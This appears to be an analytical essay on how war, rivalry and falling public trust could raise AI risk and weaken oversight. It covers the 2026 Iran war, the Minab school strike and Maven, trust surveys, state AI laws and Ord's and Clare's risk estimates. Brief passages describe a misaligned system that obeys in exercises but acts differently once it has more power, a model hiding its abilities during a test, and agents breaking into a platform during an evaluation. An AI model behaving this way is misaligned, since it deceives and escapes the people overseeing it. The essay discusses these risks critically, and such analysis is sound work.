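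The researchers raise three objections to their own argument. Commanders may prefer predictable systems, because a weapon that fails in battle can be disastrous for them. Safety measures may barely reduce speed or capability, in which case people in a hurry would have no reason to skimp on them. Ordinary competition between AI developers may create just as much pressure without a war.

Commanders' preference for predictable systems helps guard against unreliable AI, but offers only limited protection against misaligned AI. They would reject a system that often misidentified tanks, but might have no reason to reject one that followed orders in every exercise, even if it would act differently once it had more power.

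War can also make loss of control more likely by leading states to give AI systems wider permissions. It can leave a state short of officials, analysts and officers, and AI can do some of their work. Kempkey and colleagues think this is most likely in fragile states after years of fighting. A system that takes over such work may gain access to secret information, the power to issue commands and permission to act without human approval. Each of these would help a misaligned system pursue its own goals, and the last would also remove the people most likely to notice it doing so.

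One counterargument is that giving AI new permissions need not weaken human control. A government can require a person to approve important actions and keep the power to override the system. AI might also strengthen a weak state by improving its records and reducing corruption. Much depends on whether AI assists officials or replaces them. A government with too few officials has a strong reason to use AI in their place, but is also the least able to supervise it.

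The third route concerns failures that are hard to detect and correct. Leaders who expect early use of AI to decide a war may build it into their forces so thoroughly that removing it later becomes very costly. Several armies may also deploy AI systems that interact in ways nobody planned, so that harm results even if each system works as intended on its own. Outsiders would then face three problems:

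- **Observation:** they may have no reliable information about what is happening in a war zone.
- **Attribution:** they may be unable to tell whether an AI system, a human order or an enemy attack caused the harm.
- **Intervention:** they may know which system is responsible but have no legal authority or safe access to shut it down.

Kempkey and colleagues reply that satellite images and other public data could make war zones easier to observe, that some armed forces adopt technology slowly, and that an isolated AI system has few others to interact with. They suspect that intervention is a bigger problem than observation. That seems right, since seeing in a satellite image that something has gone wrong doesn't give anyone a way to shut the system down.

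All three routes require someone in a smaller war to have AI capable enough to escape control. Most armed groups and poor states do not build such systems, though they may obtain them as developers release powerful models for anyone to download. A great power fighting a weaker state already has access to the most capable AI. But there is little evidence that war leads to loss of control. One of the recent incidents the researchers cite, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, happened during an evaluation, not a war. War could also slow AI down, for instance by interrupting the supply of chips.

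### The 2026 war on Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, allows a partial test of the claim about early deployment. Seven weeks earlier, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). His memo requires a schedule for putting the newest AI models into service within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

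The memo is evidence against the idea that armed forces will insist on predictable systems. But it doesn't define "alignment", and we can't tell from a senior leader's order how much risk commanders in the field accept. The pressure for speed continued after the war began. In June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), it replaced a policy that put cautious governance first with one that put speed first.

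The main AI-enabled system in the war was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested munitions. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, describes Anthropic's model Claude as an extra layer of reasoning inside Maven.

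Accounts differ on how much Claude did to identify targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not create targets directly, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. These averages do not show how long anyone spent checking each target, since planners could have prepared many beforehand. But speed was clearly a goal, and it had benefits. Brennan cites an Air Force commander who credited AI with cutting the time to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A military that gains this much from AI has a strong reason not to wait for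 more testing.

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November, so most of what is known about the cause comes from the press.

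Most reports identify outdated information as a main cause. Just Security reports a preliminary finding that the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry for the target was out of date. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but nobody saw the note because the military's systems were not connected. Satellite images had also shown new walls and a separate entrance. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military experts say it is unclear whether anyone asked for a review comparing newer images with older ones.

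Reports disagree more about the part AI played. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Its investigation lists over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts, so the headline of Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the findings. Semafor's sources blame people instead. Claude's role is more doubtful than Maven's. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that the military may not have used the part of Maven that Claude powers, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target.

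Iran has publicly accused the United States of using Palantir's and Anthropic's products in the war (International Business Times, *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision at Minab.

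A human's final approval is a weak safeguard if that person has little time and the same outdated information as the machine. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, and that mistakes will follow. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, said such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. If AI only copies what the military already does, it can make the same errors faster. But militaries have long made such errors without AI. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

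None of this amounts to loss of control. In the accounts of Minab, the operators meant to strike the site because they believed it was a military target. No report describes a system pursuing its own goals, or anyone trying and failing to switch Maven off. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Feldstein's warning about "meaningful human control" is about people approving strikes they have not properly checked.

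Minab is evidence about haste and human oversight, and it bears on loss of control only indirectly. If operators have too little time to notice that a file is out of date, they would probably also struggle to notice that a misaligned system had slanted its recommendations. The war on Iran does not help to predict whether any army will deploy such a system.

Maven's later history fits the worry about commitments that are hard to reverse. In March, within weeks of the strike, the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that no rule requires the military to pause and allow an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. The Pentagon can still change or cancel Maven, but each year of dependence on it will make that harder.

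The war with Iran is also weak evidence that fighting caused the haste. Hegseth issued the January memo, with its order to deploy new models within 30 days, before the war, and justified it by a race with America's adversaries for military dominance in AI. That supports the researchers' doubt that smaller wars add much to the pressure that competition already creates.

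## What does declining trust do to the oversight of AI?

Rivalry and war put pressure on the people who build and use AI, and distrust inside a country could weaken the people who check them, such as regulators, judges, journalists and outside evaluators. Survey researchers separate institutional trust (confidence in governments and other bodies) from interpersonal trust (confidence in other people generally), and neither has fallen everywhere.

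### What the surveys show

The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) provides the broadest recent figures on institutional trust. It reports a survey of 33 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and most of them took part in autumn 2025. On average, 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had little or none. In the 18 countries with data for all three rounds, the share with high or moderately high trust fell from 43.2% in 2021 to 40.8% in 2023, then recovered to 42.7%. Trust changed much more in some countries, rising by 22 percentage points in Japan between 2021 and 2025 and falling in France, Greece and Chile between 2023 and 2025.

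People trust the police, courts and armed forces most, and they trust local government and the civil service more than the national government. Across the world's democracies, trust in parliaments and governments fell between 1990 and 2019, while trust in the police and the civil service rose. Civil servants and courts would do much of the daily work of overseeing AI, and the public still trusts them more than it trusts politicians.

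The OECD survey did not cover the United States or China, the two countries that matter most to AI. Trust in government is far lower in the United States than the OECD average. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports that 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time in September 2025, compared with 73% in 1958. Most of that fall had happened by 1980, long before social media or chatbots. The share recovered for a while in the 1980s and again around 2001, but it has not been above 30% since 2007.

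Americans' trust also depends on who is president. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, trust fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans.

Interpersonal trust looks healthier. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025) covers 25 countries. The share of adults who think most people can be trusted ranges from 14% in Turkey to 83% in Sweden, and is 55% in the United States. Since 2020, that share has risen by 13 points in Germany and 12 in Sweden, and fallen by 6 in France.

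These levels are rough. Our World in Data puts France at about 26%, but Pew found 35% even among French adults with less education and 61% among those with more. In Indonesia, Pew's figure rose from 41% to 53% in a single year, faster than people's views of their neighbours normally change.

The claim that trust is declining fits trust in the American federal government well, but it fits the recent OECD average poorly, and Pew's figures on interpersonal trust give it little support. The American case still matters more than that of a typical country because so many of the leading AI companies are there.

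### Rules that do not outlast a government

Distrust could make AI rules less durable. If each party's voters distrust the government whenever the other party runs it, a new president can please supporters by undoing the last president's rules. Companies that expect a rule to be undone then have less reason to spend money complying with it.

The obvious example is Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It required leading AI companies to share safety test results for powerful systems with the federal government (*Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*, Bloomberg Government, 2025), and it led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute. Trump revoked it, along with many other Biden orders, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term (*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO*, legal alert, 2025).

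IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reports that the repeal ended the duty to submit test results and halted unfinished rules, but that completed reports and recommendations would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them. The most demanding part had never become permanent. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring companies to report their plans to train powerful models or acquire large computing clusters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* points out that the Biden administration left office without publishing the final version.

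It is hard to blame all this on distrust. Any president can revoke a predecessor's order, however much the public trusts the government. AI policy had also survived an earlier change of party. An expert quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that AI orders from Trump's first term carried over into the Biden years and that Biden's order built on them. Trust was low then too. In April 2021, 24% of Americans and only 9% of Republicans trusted the federal government. Since trust was low both when policy carried over in 2021 and when it was reversed in 2025, something else must explain the difference. The legal form of the rules at least explains why the reversal was so easy, since repealing a law would have required Congress to act.

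### Warnings that people do not believe

Overseeing AI requires evidence that few people can check for themselves. If an evaluator reports that a model hid its abilities during a test, most legislators can't rerun the test, so they have to decide whether to believe the evaluator.

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, treat this as a matter of "epistemic security". They call a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the ways people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. In *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, CSER, the Cambridge research centre behind the project, describes the six invented crises that workshop participants explored. They included a pandemic, an economic collapse and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction.

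Four weaknesses kept appearing in these exercises. Hostile or careless people can spread falsehoods more easily than before. Essential messages get lost because there is so much information. Closed communities form quickly and reject whatever contradicts them, and new technology makes it harder to judge whether a source is reliable. The researchers argue that people are less likely to act together if they don't agree on what the crisis is or whether the proposed response will work.

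The reaction to Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown in September 2026 shows how declining trust could affect AI oversight. Some critics read the warning as an attempt to protect Anthropic's market position. Even if they are right about the motive, the danger could be real, but a legislator who can't assess the technical evidence may have to judge the warning mostly by its apparent motive.

Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that societies need more epistemic security than they used to in order to prepare for the risks they now face. This argument doesn't depend on trust having declined, and Seger does not claim that epistemic security is in an especially bad state or that the threats to it will get much worse. If this is right, stable survey figures are only mildly reassuring, because a level of trust that was once sufficient may no longer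 be enough. But the argument is hard to test without a way to measure how much epistemic security a society needs.

*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes four more invented crises, which 30 experts worked through in September 2025. In one, hostile states spend months exaggerating real weaknesses in British banks. Small thefts from accounts then come to light and look like proof of a cover-up. Deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people) show trusted financial figures adding to the panic, and official reassurances fail because people already suspect the officials. Part of this scenario happened in 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp led customers of Metro Bank to withdraw their money, although the bank was solvent.

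Scenarios like this show how one failure could lead to another, but not how likely the whole chain is. The experts met to explore ways that failures of information could cause or worsen a crisis, so they were likely to find some. The report from the workshops, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), also refers to rising distrust in government. In the OECD's figures, trust in the British government fell sharply between 2021 and 2023 but had recovered to within two points of its 2021 level by 2025.

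### Would people comply in an emergency?

In an AI emergency, a government might ask people to stop using a service, disconnect their machines, ignore forged messages or put up with a long outage. People who distrust the government, or who expect their neighbours to ignore the request, may not comply. The best evidence for this comes from the COVID-19 pandemic.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a study in *The Lancet*, compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It used estimates of infections and deaths that correct for cases missing from official counts, and adjusted the infection rates for conditions governments can't easily change, such as season, altitude, population density and national income. It then tested 28 other factors one at a time, including health spending, corruption, preparedness scores and both kinds of trust.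 Because testing so many factors is likely to produce some links by chance, the study used a much stricter standard of statistical significance than usual.

Both kinds of trust passed. The table shows how much of the variation in infection rates between countries each kind accounted for, and how many infections the world might have avoided if trust in every country had been at least as high as in Denmark, which ranks above about three-quarters of countries. The ranges are 95% uncertainty intervals.

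| Kind of trust | Share of variation in infections | Fewer infections worldwide at Denmark's level |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 7.4% | 12.9% (5.7% to 17.8%) |
| Interpersonal trust | 16.5% | 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%) |

Expert scores for countries' pandemic readiness had no meaningful link with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored low but kept both rates low. Bollyky and colleagues think the scores fail to capture poor leadership and dysfunctional politics, though they add that the scores weren't designed to predict outcomes. A government's written plans for an AI emergency could be an equally poor guide to how it would perform.

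The study partly supports the idea that trust helps people comply. Higher trust was associated with higher vaccination rates in the richer countries. It was also associated with fewer infections in the first ten months, before vaccines were available, so vaccination can't be the only explanation. The study found that movement fell further in less corrupt countries, but it reports no such link for trust, so it doesn't show that trust reduced infections by keeping people at home. Trust was also not associated with a lower death rate among those infected.

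Bollyky and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison between countries can't show that trust caused any of this. The 40% figure holds only if the link is causal. They tested each factor separately, so trust may be a proxy for something else. Countries with low interpersonal trust tend to have more corruption and income inequality, and corruption was also significantly linked to infections, though inequality was not. About 61% of the variation remained unexplained even after accounting for both kinds of trust.

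Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems, because national differences in laws and health systems can't affect the results. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower mortality where people trusted each other more. It used surveys from 2002 to 2018, so the pandemic can't have caused the differences in trust. Income inequality may still explain part of the pattern.

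It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Slowing a virus requires millions of people to change their behaviour for months, whereas shutting down a dangerous AI system would depend mostly on a few developers, data centre operators and officials. The COVID-19 evidence is more relevant to disasters that AI might help cause, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on the banking system, where the public's reaction could determine how severe the harm is.

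Interpersonal trust also had the larger effect in the study, and Pew Research Center's surveys do not show a general decline in it. It might also help before an emergency. Pew found that people who trust others are more likely to support cooperative foreign policies, though that is very different from trust between rival governments.

### Does AI itself erode trust?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists "epistemic erosion" as a risk of AI, meaning that AI-made content makes it harder to tell truth from fiction. People may believe a fake, or they may see so many fakes that they stop believing genuine evidence. Disbelief could damage oversight more, because a company could dismiss a real leaked document as a forgery.

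There are plenty of examples of harm. A deepfake of Martin Lewis, a well-known British personal finance adviser, persuaded one person to put £76,000 into a fund that did not exist, according to Seger. Officials can also damage their own credibility. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (2026) describes three official documents, released between May 2025 and April 2026, that relied partly on research that did not exist. By one count, a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency had 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492. South Africa withdrew a draft national policy on AI after journalists found fault with at least six of its 67 academic citations.

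Examples like these don't show that AI has lowered trust across a whole society, and there is little measured evidence that it has. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies. Of those on social cohesion, 51% took a negative view of AI's effects, but that share doesn't measure how large the effects are, and 64% of the studies were conceptual, meaning that they made an argument without collecting data. The category also covers surveillance, misinformation and the concentration of power, as well as trust.

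Use of AI chatbots and image generators spread very quickly between 2023 and 2025, but surveys found that average trust in government across the OECD barely changed. If AI were having a large and general effect on trust, it would probably have shown up by now, unless something else cancelled it out. A slower effect could still be building, and so could a narrower one that these surveys don't cover, such as growing doubt about video evidence. AI also can't have caused the long American decline in trust, most of which happened before 1980.

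### When distrust produces oversight

On one view, distrust of AI companies is useful because it creates demand for laws. People who trusted the companies to police themselves would see little need for laws.

Three American states have passed such rules since Trump revoked the federal order. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

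All of these laws give outsiders something to inspect, so nobody has to take a company's word. They are good evidence that a country with very low trust in its national government can still regulate AI, but weaker evidence that distrust caused the regulation, since legislators may have been responding to the gap left by the federal repeal or to particular incidents. A law also needs an agency willing and able to enforce it. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

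The November 2026 elections largely support the same conclusion. By CNBC's count, local ballots in ten states included 41 measures on data centres, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly while groups favouring safety rules did well. It thought strong federal legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. But it said AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

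Public hostility can give politicians a reason to act on AI, but it does not necessarily push them towards the measures that would reduce the most serious risks. Capital B reported that opponents of data centres cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Blocking a data centre for those reasons does not make an AI model easier to control, although it might slow development a little.

Distrust of companies can therefore help oversight while distrust of government hinders it, and many people distrust both. In the OECD survey, 42% thought their government would probably regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately. Only 32% thought it would probably refuse a corporation's request for a policy that would help its industry but harm society. Someone who expects the government to give in to AI companies may want strict rules and still see little point in campaigning for them.

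### Trust that a body has not earned

Surveys measure whether people trust an institution, not whether it deserves their trust, and raising trust in an institution that doesn't deserve it can make people less safe. Suppose a regulator reviews ten dangerous AI systems and catches three. If hospitals and banks doubt its approvals, they will run their own tests and may catch several of the other seven. A publicity campaign that persuaded them to rely on the regulator instead would raise trust, but all seven systems would go into use.

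Trust in government often changes independently of how well the government performs. American Democrats' trust in the federal government fell by 26 points in 16 months while Republicans' trust rose by 15, and the government can't have become both much worse and much better at its job. The OECD describes years of improvement in Greece's public finances and administration, yet Greeks' trust in their national government fell between 2023 and 2025. The OECD suggests that opinion may lag behind events, especially after a crisis as deep as Greece's in the 2010s.

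The COVID-19 study also gives some reason to care about how institutions behave as well as how people feel about them. Lower corruption was associated with fewer infections, higher vaccination and larger reductions in movement. In South Africa, journalists exposed the faulty citations in the draft AI policy because they refused to take an official document on trust, and a campaign to raise confidence in the government would not have corrected those citations.

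Efforts to rebuild trust are therefore most likely to make AI safer when they start by making regulators and companies more reliable and easier to check. The audits in Illinois could help if the auditors are competent and independent, because their findings would give people a reason to trust some developers more and others less.

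## How much risk comes from conflict, and is reducing it a good use of effort?

Few people have tried to estimate how much danger war, rivalry and distrust add, or how hard it is to reduce them. The most useful estimates, by Toby Ord and Stephen Clare, are rough personal judgements and measure different things.

### Ord's estimate

In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, Ord measures a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall if the factor dropped from its present level to its lowest level. For great power war, the lowest level is no chance of such a war. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord guessed that ruling out war between great powers for the coming century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons.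 Since Ord put the total at one in six, the threat of great power war accounts for about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points.

This measure makes a general condition, such as hostility, directly comparable to a specific danger, such as an asteroid. Ord observed that people worried about existential risk tend to see someone who works on asteroids as a colleague, and someone who tries to ease tension between China and the United States as an outsider. Yet the risk from asteroids is far below 1% a century. The contributions of different factors can't be added up, because they overlap. Ending the threat of war and ending the race to build AI might each remove some of the same risk, in which case doing both would remove less than the sum of the two figures.

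The one in 60 figure covers every existential risk, not just AI. Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten, based on an even chance that someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity this century and a one in five chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Ord did not tell Wiblin and colleagues how much of the risk from great power war involves AI. If peace removed a tenth of each risk, the reduction in AI risk would be one percentage point. It could be larger, because hostility encourages racing, or smaller, because companies would still compete in a peaceful world.

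In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed four of the largest risks. He judged that nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen, but it was unclear whether the risks from pandemics and AI had risen or fallen overall. He gave no new numbers because the old ones were very rounded and none had changed much. The talk did not revisit the tenth of the risk attributed to great power war, but it gives some reason to think that share has grown. *The Precipice* had called such a war "almost unthinkable" in the 2020s. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Ord judged the situation much worse than anyone had expected when the book was written.

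### Clare's two probabilities

Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great power war before 2050 at about one in three. This includes any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and one of the United States, China, Russia or India on each side, so it could be far smaller than a world war. Clare started from the historical rate of about two great power wars per century, which implies a 2% chance each year and about an 80% chance of at least one by 2100. But at that rate, there was only a 20% chance of having no such war in the 80 years after 1945, which is some evidence that these wars have become rarer. After allowing for this, Clare calculated a 45% chance of a major great power war by 2100, and about a fifth by 2050.

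Clare also used forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In 2023 they gave a 17% chance of war between the United States and China by 2035, 19% for China and India by 2035, and 20% for the United States and Russia by 2050. If these wars were independent of each other, the chance of at least one would be about 46%. They probably aren't, because a world tense enough for one war is more likely to have another, which lowers the chance of at least one. One in three is therefore a fair estimate from these forecasts, though they are more than three years old. Clare considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable.

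The other estimate, from Clare, is a 0.05% to 2% chance that war does serious, lasting damage to humanity's future within a century. The top of the range draws on war statistics, which show that most wars are fairly small but a few are enormous. In a dataset of 95 wars since 1816, the median war had 8,000 battle deaths and the average was 334,000. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to this data. Under his model, any given war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, so fifty wars in a century would carry a 1.5% chance of extinction. Clare thinks this is too high, partly because leaders would have strong reasons to stop fighting first, and sets the upper limit for an extinction-level war at 1%.

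The bottom of the range is the sum of the risks from different kinds of war. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over a century, and Clare assigns half of that, 0.005%, to major wars. Clare assumes another 0.005% each for biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war, which brings the total to 0.025%. Doubling both limits, to allow for wars that ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone, gives 0.05% to 2%. The AI figure is copied from the nuclear one, so it isn't evidence of how dangerous AI would be in a war.

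Ord's 1.7% falls inside Clare's range, but the two estimates do not confirm each other because they cover different risks. Clare counts only catastrophes that a war causes directly. This leaves out cases where hostility destroys cooperation and someone then deploys a dangerous AI system by mistake, which is the route that matters most to the argument about AI safety. Ord's figure includes such indirect effects, so it is more relevant here. However, it is less well supported, because the tenth is a guess and not the result of a calculation.

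### Clare's case against the cause

Clare advises most people to work on something else, partly because so many already work on conflict. Clare starts by counting 250,000 US government employees whose jobs relate broadly to great power war and 10,000 researchers in think tanks and universities. If 5% of their effort goes to the most important issues, that equals the work of about 13,000 people. Including other countries could double or triple the number. By comparison, Clare counted about 400 people working on existential risks from AI.

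The AI figure is out of date. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that about 1,000 people research AI alignment and control. His estimate excludes policy work, so the whole field has probably grown by more than the two numbers suggest. There seems to be no newer count for conflict, and the old one depends heavily on the assumed 5% share. If the true share is 1%, the total falls to 2,600.

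It is also hard to know which policies would help. Some researchers argue that large nuclear arsenals make great power war less likely but smaller wars more likely, because smaller wars seem safer to fight when neither side wants to escalate. Persuading a government to cut its arsenal might therefore raise or lower the total risk. If a third of all peace efforts backfired, and did as much harm as the others did good, the average benefit would be only a third of what it would be if they all succeeded. Clare concludes that people in this field should try to improve decisions case by case, rather than campaign for particular policies.

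Clare guesses that conflict is at least ten times harder to reduce than the risk of a biotechnology catastrophe, but this guess doesn't compare conflict with AI. Todd calls preventing pandemics an unusually solvable problem, but says people disagree radically on what to do about AI. If AI risk is five times harder to reduce than pandemic risk, then Clare's guess implies that conflict is at least twice as hard to reduce as AI risk, rather than at least ten times.

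Dividing Clare's figure of ten by the five risks that lower tension would reduce gives two, close to the two- or threefold advantage that Clare thinks people should have before choosing to work on conflict. This assumes that the five risks are equally large and that peace work reduces each as well as targeted work could. Ord's figures suggest otherwise. He puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, and his figures imply that even completely ending the threat of great power war would remove only a tenth of the total risk.

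### The break-even point

A fuller comparison needs three quantities. R is the risk that targeted work addresses, in this case AI. C is the risk that conflict contributes. The third, k, is how many times harder it is to reduce conflict. If some amount of effort would cut R by a fraction x, the same effort would cut C by x/k. Targeted work then removes x × R of risk, and peace work removes x × C/k. Peace work does more good only if:

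C/k > R

With Ord's figures, C is 1/60 and R is 1/10, so k would have to be below one-sixth, which means reducing conflict would have to be more than six times easier than reducing AI risk.

For example, suppose a project could cut AI risk by 1%, from 10% to 9.9%, which removes one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe. If conflict is ten times harder to reduce, the same effort would cut conflict-driven risk by 0.1%, which removes one chance in 60,000. If conflict is only twice as hard to reduce, the effort removes one chance in 12,000. Targeted work on AI therefore removes 60 times as much risk in the first case and 12 times as much in the second.

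People disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. The table uses estimates that Todd collects alongside Ord's, and keeps C at one in 60. The estimates do not all describe the same outcome.

| Who | What they estimated | AI risk (R) | How many times easier reducing conflict must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | Over 5% | At least 3 |
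| Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 6 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Human extinction within 30 years | 10–20% | 6–12 |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | 15 |

Keeping C fixed is artificial, because anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous than Ord does will probably also think conflict adds more risk through AI. Someone who cares only about AI risk can more simply ask what share of it comes from conflict. If the share is a tenth, peace work has to be ten times easier than targeted work to achieve as much, however large AI risk is. In Ord's case it has to be only six times easier, because peace also reduces other risks.

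### What could reverse the result

Conflict may drive a larger share of the risk than Ord thought. Someone who believes that safety needs many years of slower development, and that rivalry with China is the main obstacle to slowing down, might attribute half of AI risk to conflict. Smaller wars, political instability and distrust could add more, though their effects partly overlap with those of great power war. But Ord puts total existential risk at one in six. Even if conflict were behind all of it, peace work would do more good than AI work only if k were below about 1.7, so a larger C can't make up the difference if reducing conflict is ten times harder than reducing AI risk.

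The relative difficulty may change as the AI field grows. The first people to join a field can take the most promising projects, so later arrivals tend to achieve less. Suppose that each doubling of a field's workforce cuts its risk by the same fraction. With 1,000 people working on AI and 13,000 on conflict, one more person would cut AI risk by 13 times as large a fraction as they would cut conflict risk, which is close to Clare's tenfold guess. If the AI field also grew to 13,000, the two risks would be equally hard to reduce and k would be 1. AI work would still do six times as much good, because AI risk is larger. On these assumptions, peace work would do as much good as AI work only once 78,000 people were working on AI risk. The headcounts are too rough to take that number literally, but the AI field would clearly have to become many times larger.

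Some conflict work may be much more neglected than average. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. After it withdrew, Ord said, experts had to look for other careers when the world needed them more than at any time in three decades. A grant that kept some of them in the field might do far more good than typical peace work. But a neglected project usually addresses only part of the conflict-driven risk. If it could prevent only accidental nuclear war, and that made up a tenth of the conflict-driven risk, the project would address a risk of one in 600. It would then have to be 60 times easier than AI work to be as good a use of effort.

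Some projects could reduce both AI risk and conflict, so they don't fit the formula, which assumes that a given effort reduces only one. For example, 80,000 Hours recommends that people develop expertise in both geopolitics and AI, and suggests unofficial meetings between Americans and Chinese as one way to use it. Such meetings, if they were about AI, could make AI safer directly and also ease tension. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, an essay on how people study existential risks, objects to dividing them into nearly independent "cause areas", and that objection applies to this formula.

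The value of peace work may also depend on how well technical work goes, and vice versa. Suppose AI goes well only if researchers find a reliable safety method and developers take the time to use it, and each has a 50% chance. AI then goes well 25% of the time, and raising either chance by ten percentage points adds five points. If the chance of finding a method rises to 90%, raising it another ten points still adds five, but raising the chance that developers use it by ten points adds nine. Giving developers time is therefore worth more when technical work goes better. The break-even formula leaves this out because it treats the two efforts separately.

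Finally, k differs from person to person. If conflict is twice as hard to reduce as AI risk for people in general, someone would have to be 12 times better suited to conflict work to do more good there. That is a lot to expect of a student choosing a degree, but an experienced diplomat with no technical training may easily have such an advantage.

### Broad and targeted work

The calculation so far assumes that people know which danger to target. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead questioned how often they do. Beckstead's thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, distinguishes between broad and targeted ways to improve the long-term future. Targeted work aims at a specific effect, such as preventing an engineered pandemic. Broad work improves general conditions and relies on benefits that nobody can foresee in detail. In a talk that July, *How to compare broad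 and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead asked whether to focus on particular challenges or make humanity better able to deal with many possible ones.

The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes a thought experiment from Beckstead's case for broad work. Someone in 1500 reads a story about a telephone and wants future people to have fast long-distance communication. Drafting designs would be useless, because the reader has no idea how a telephone might work. Becoming a teacher, or resisting political and religious threats to science, would do more to help later generations invent the telephone.

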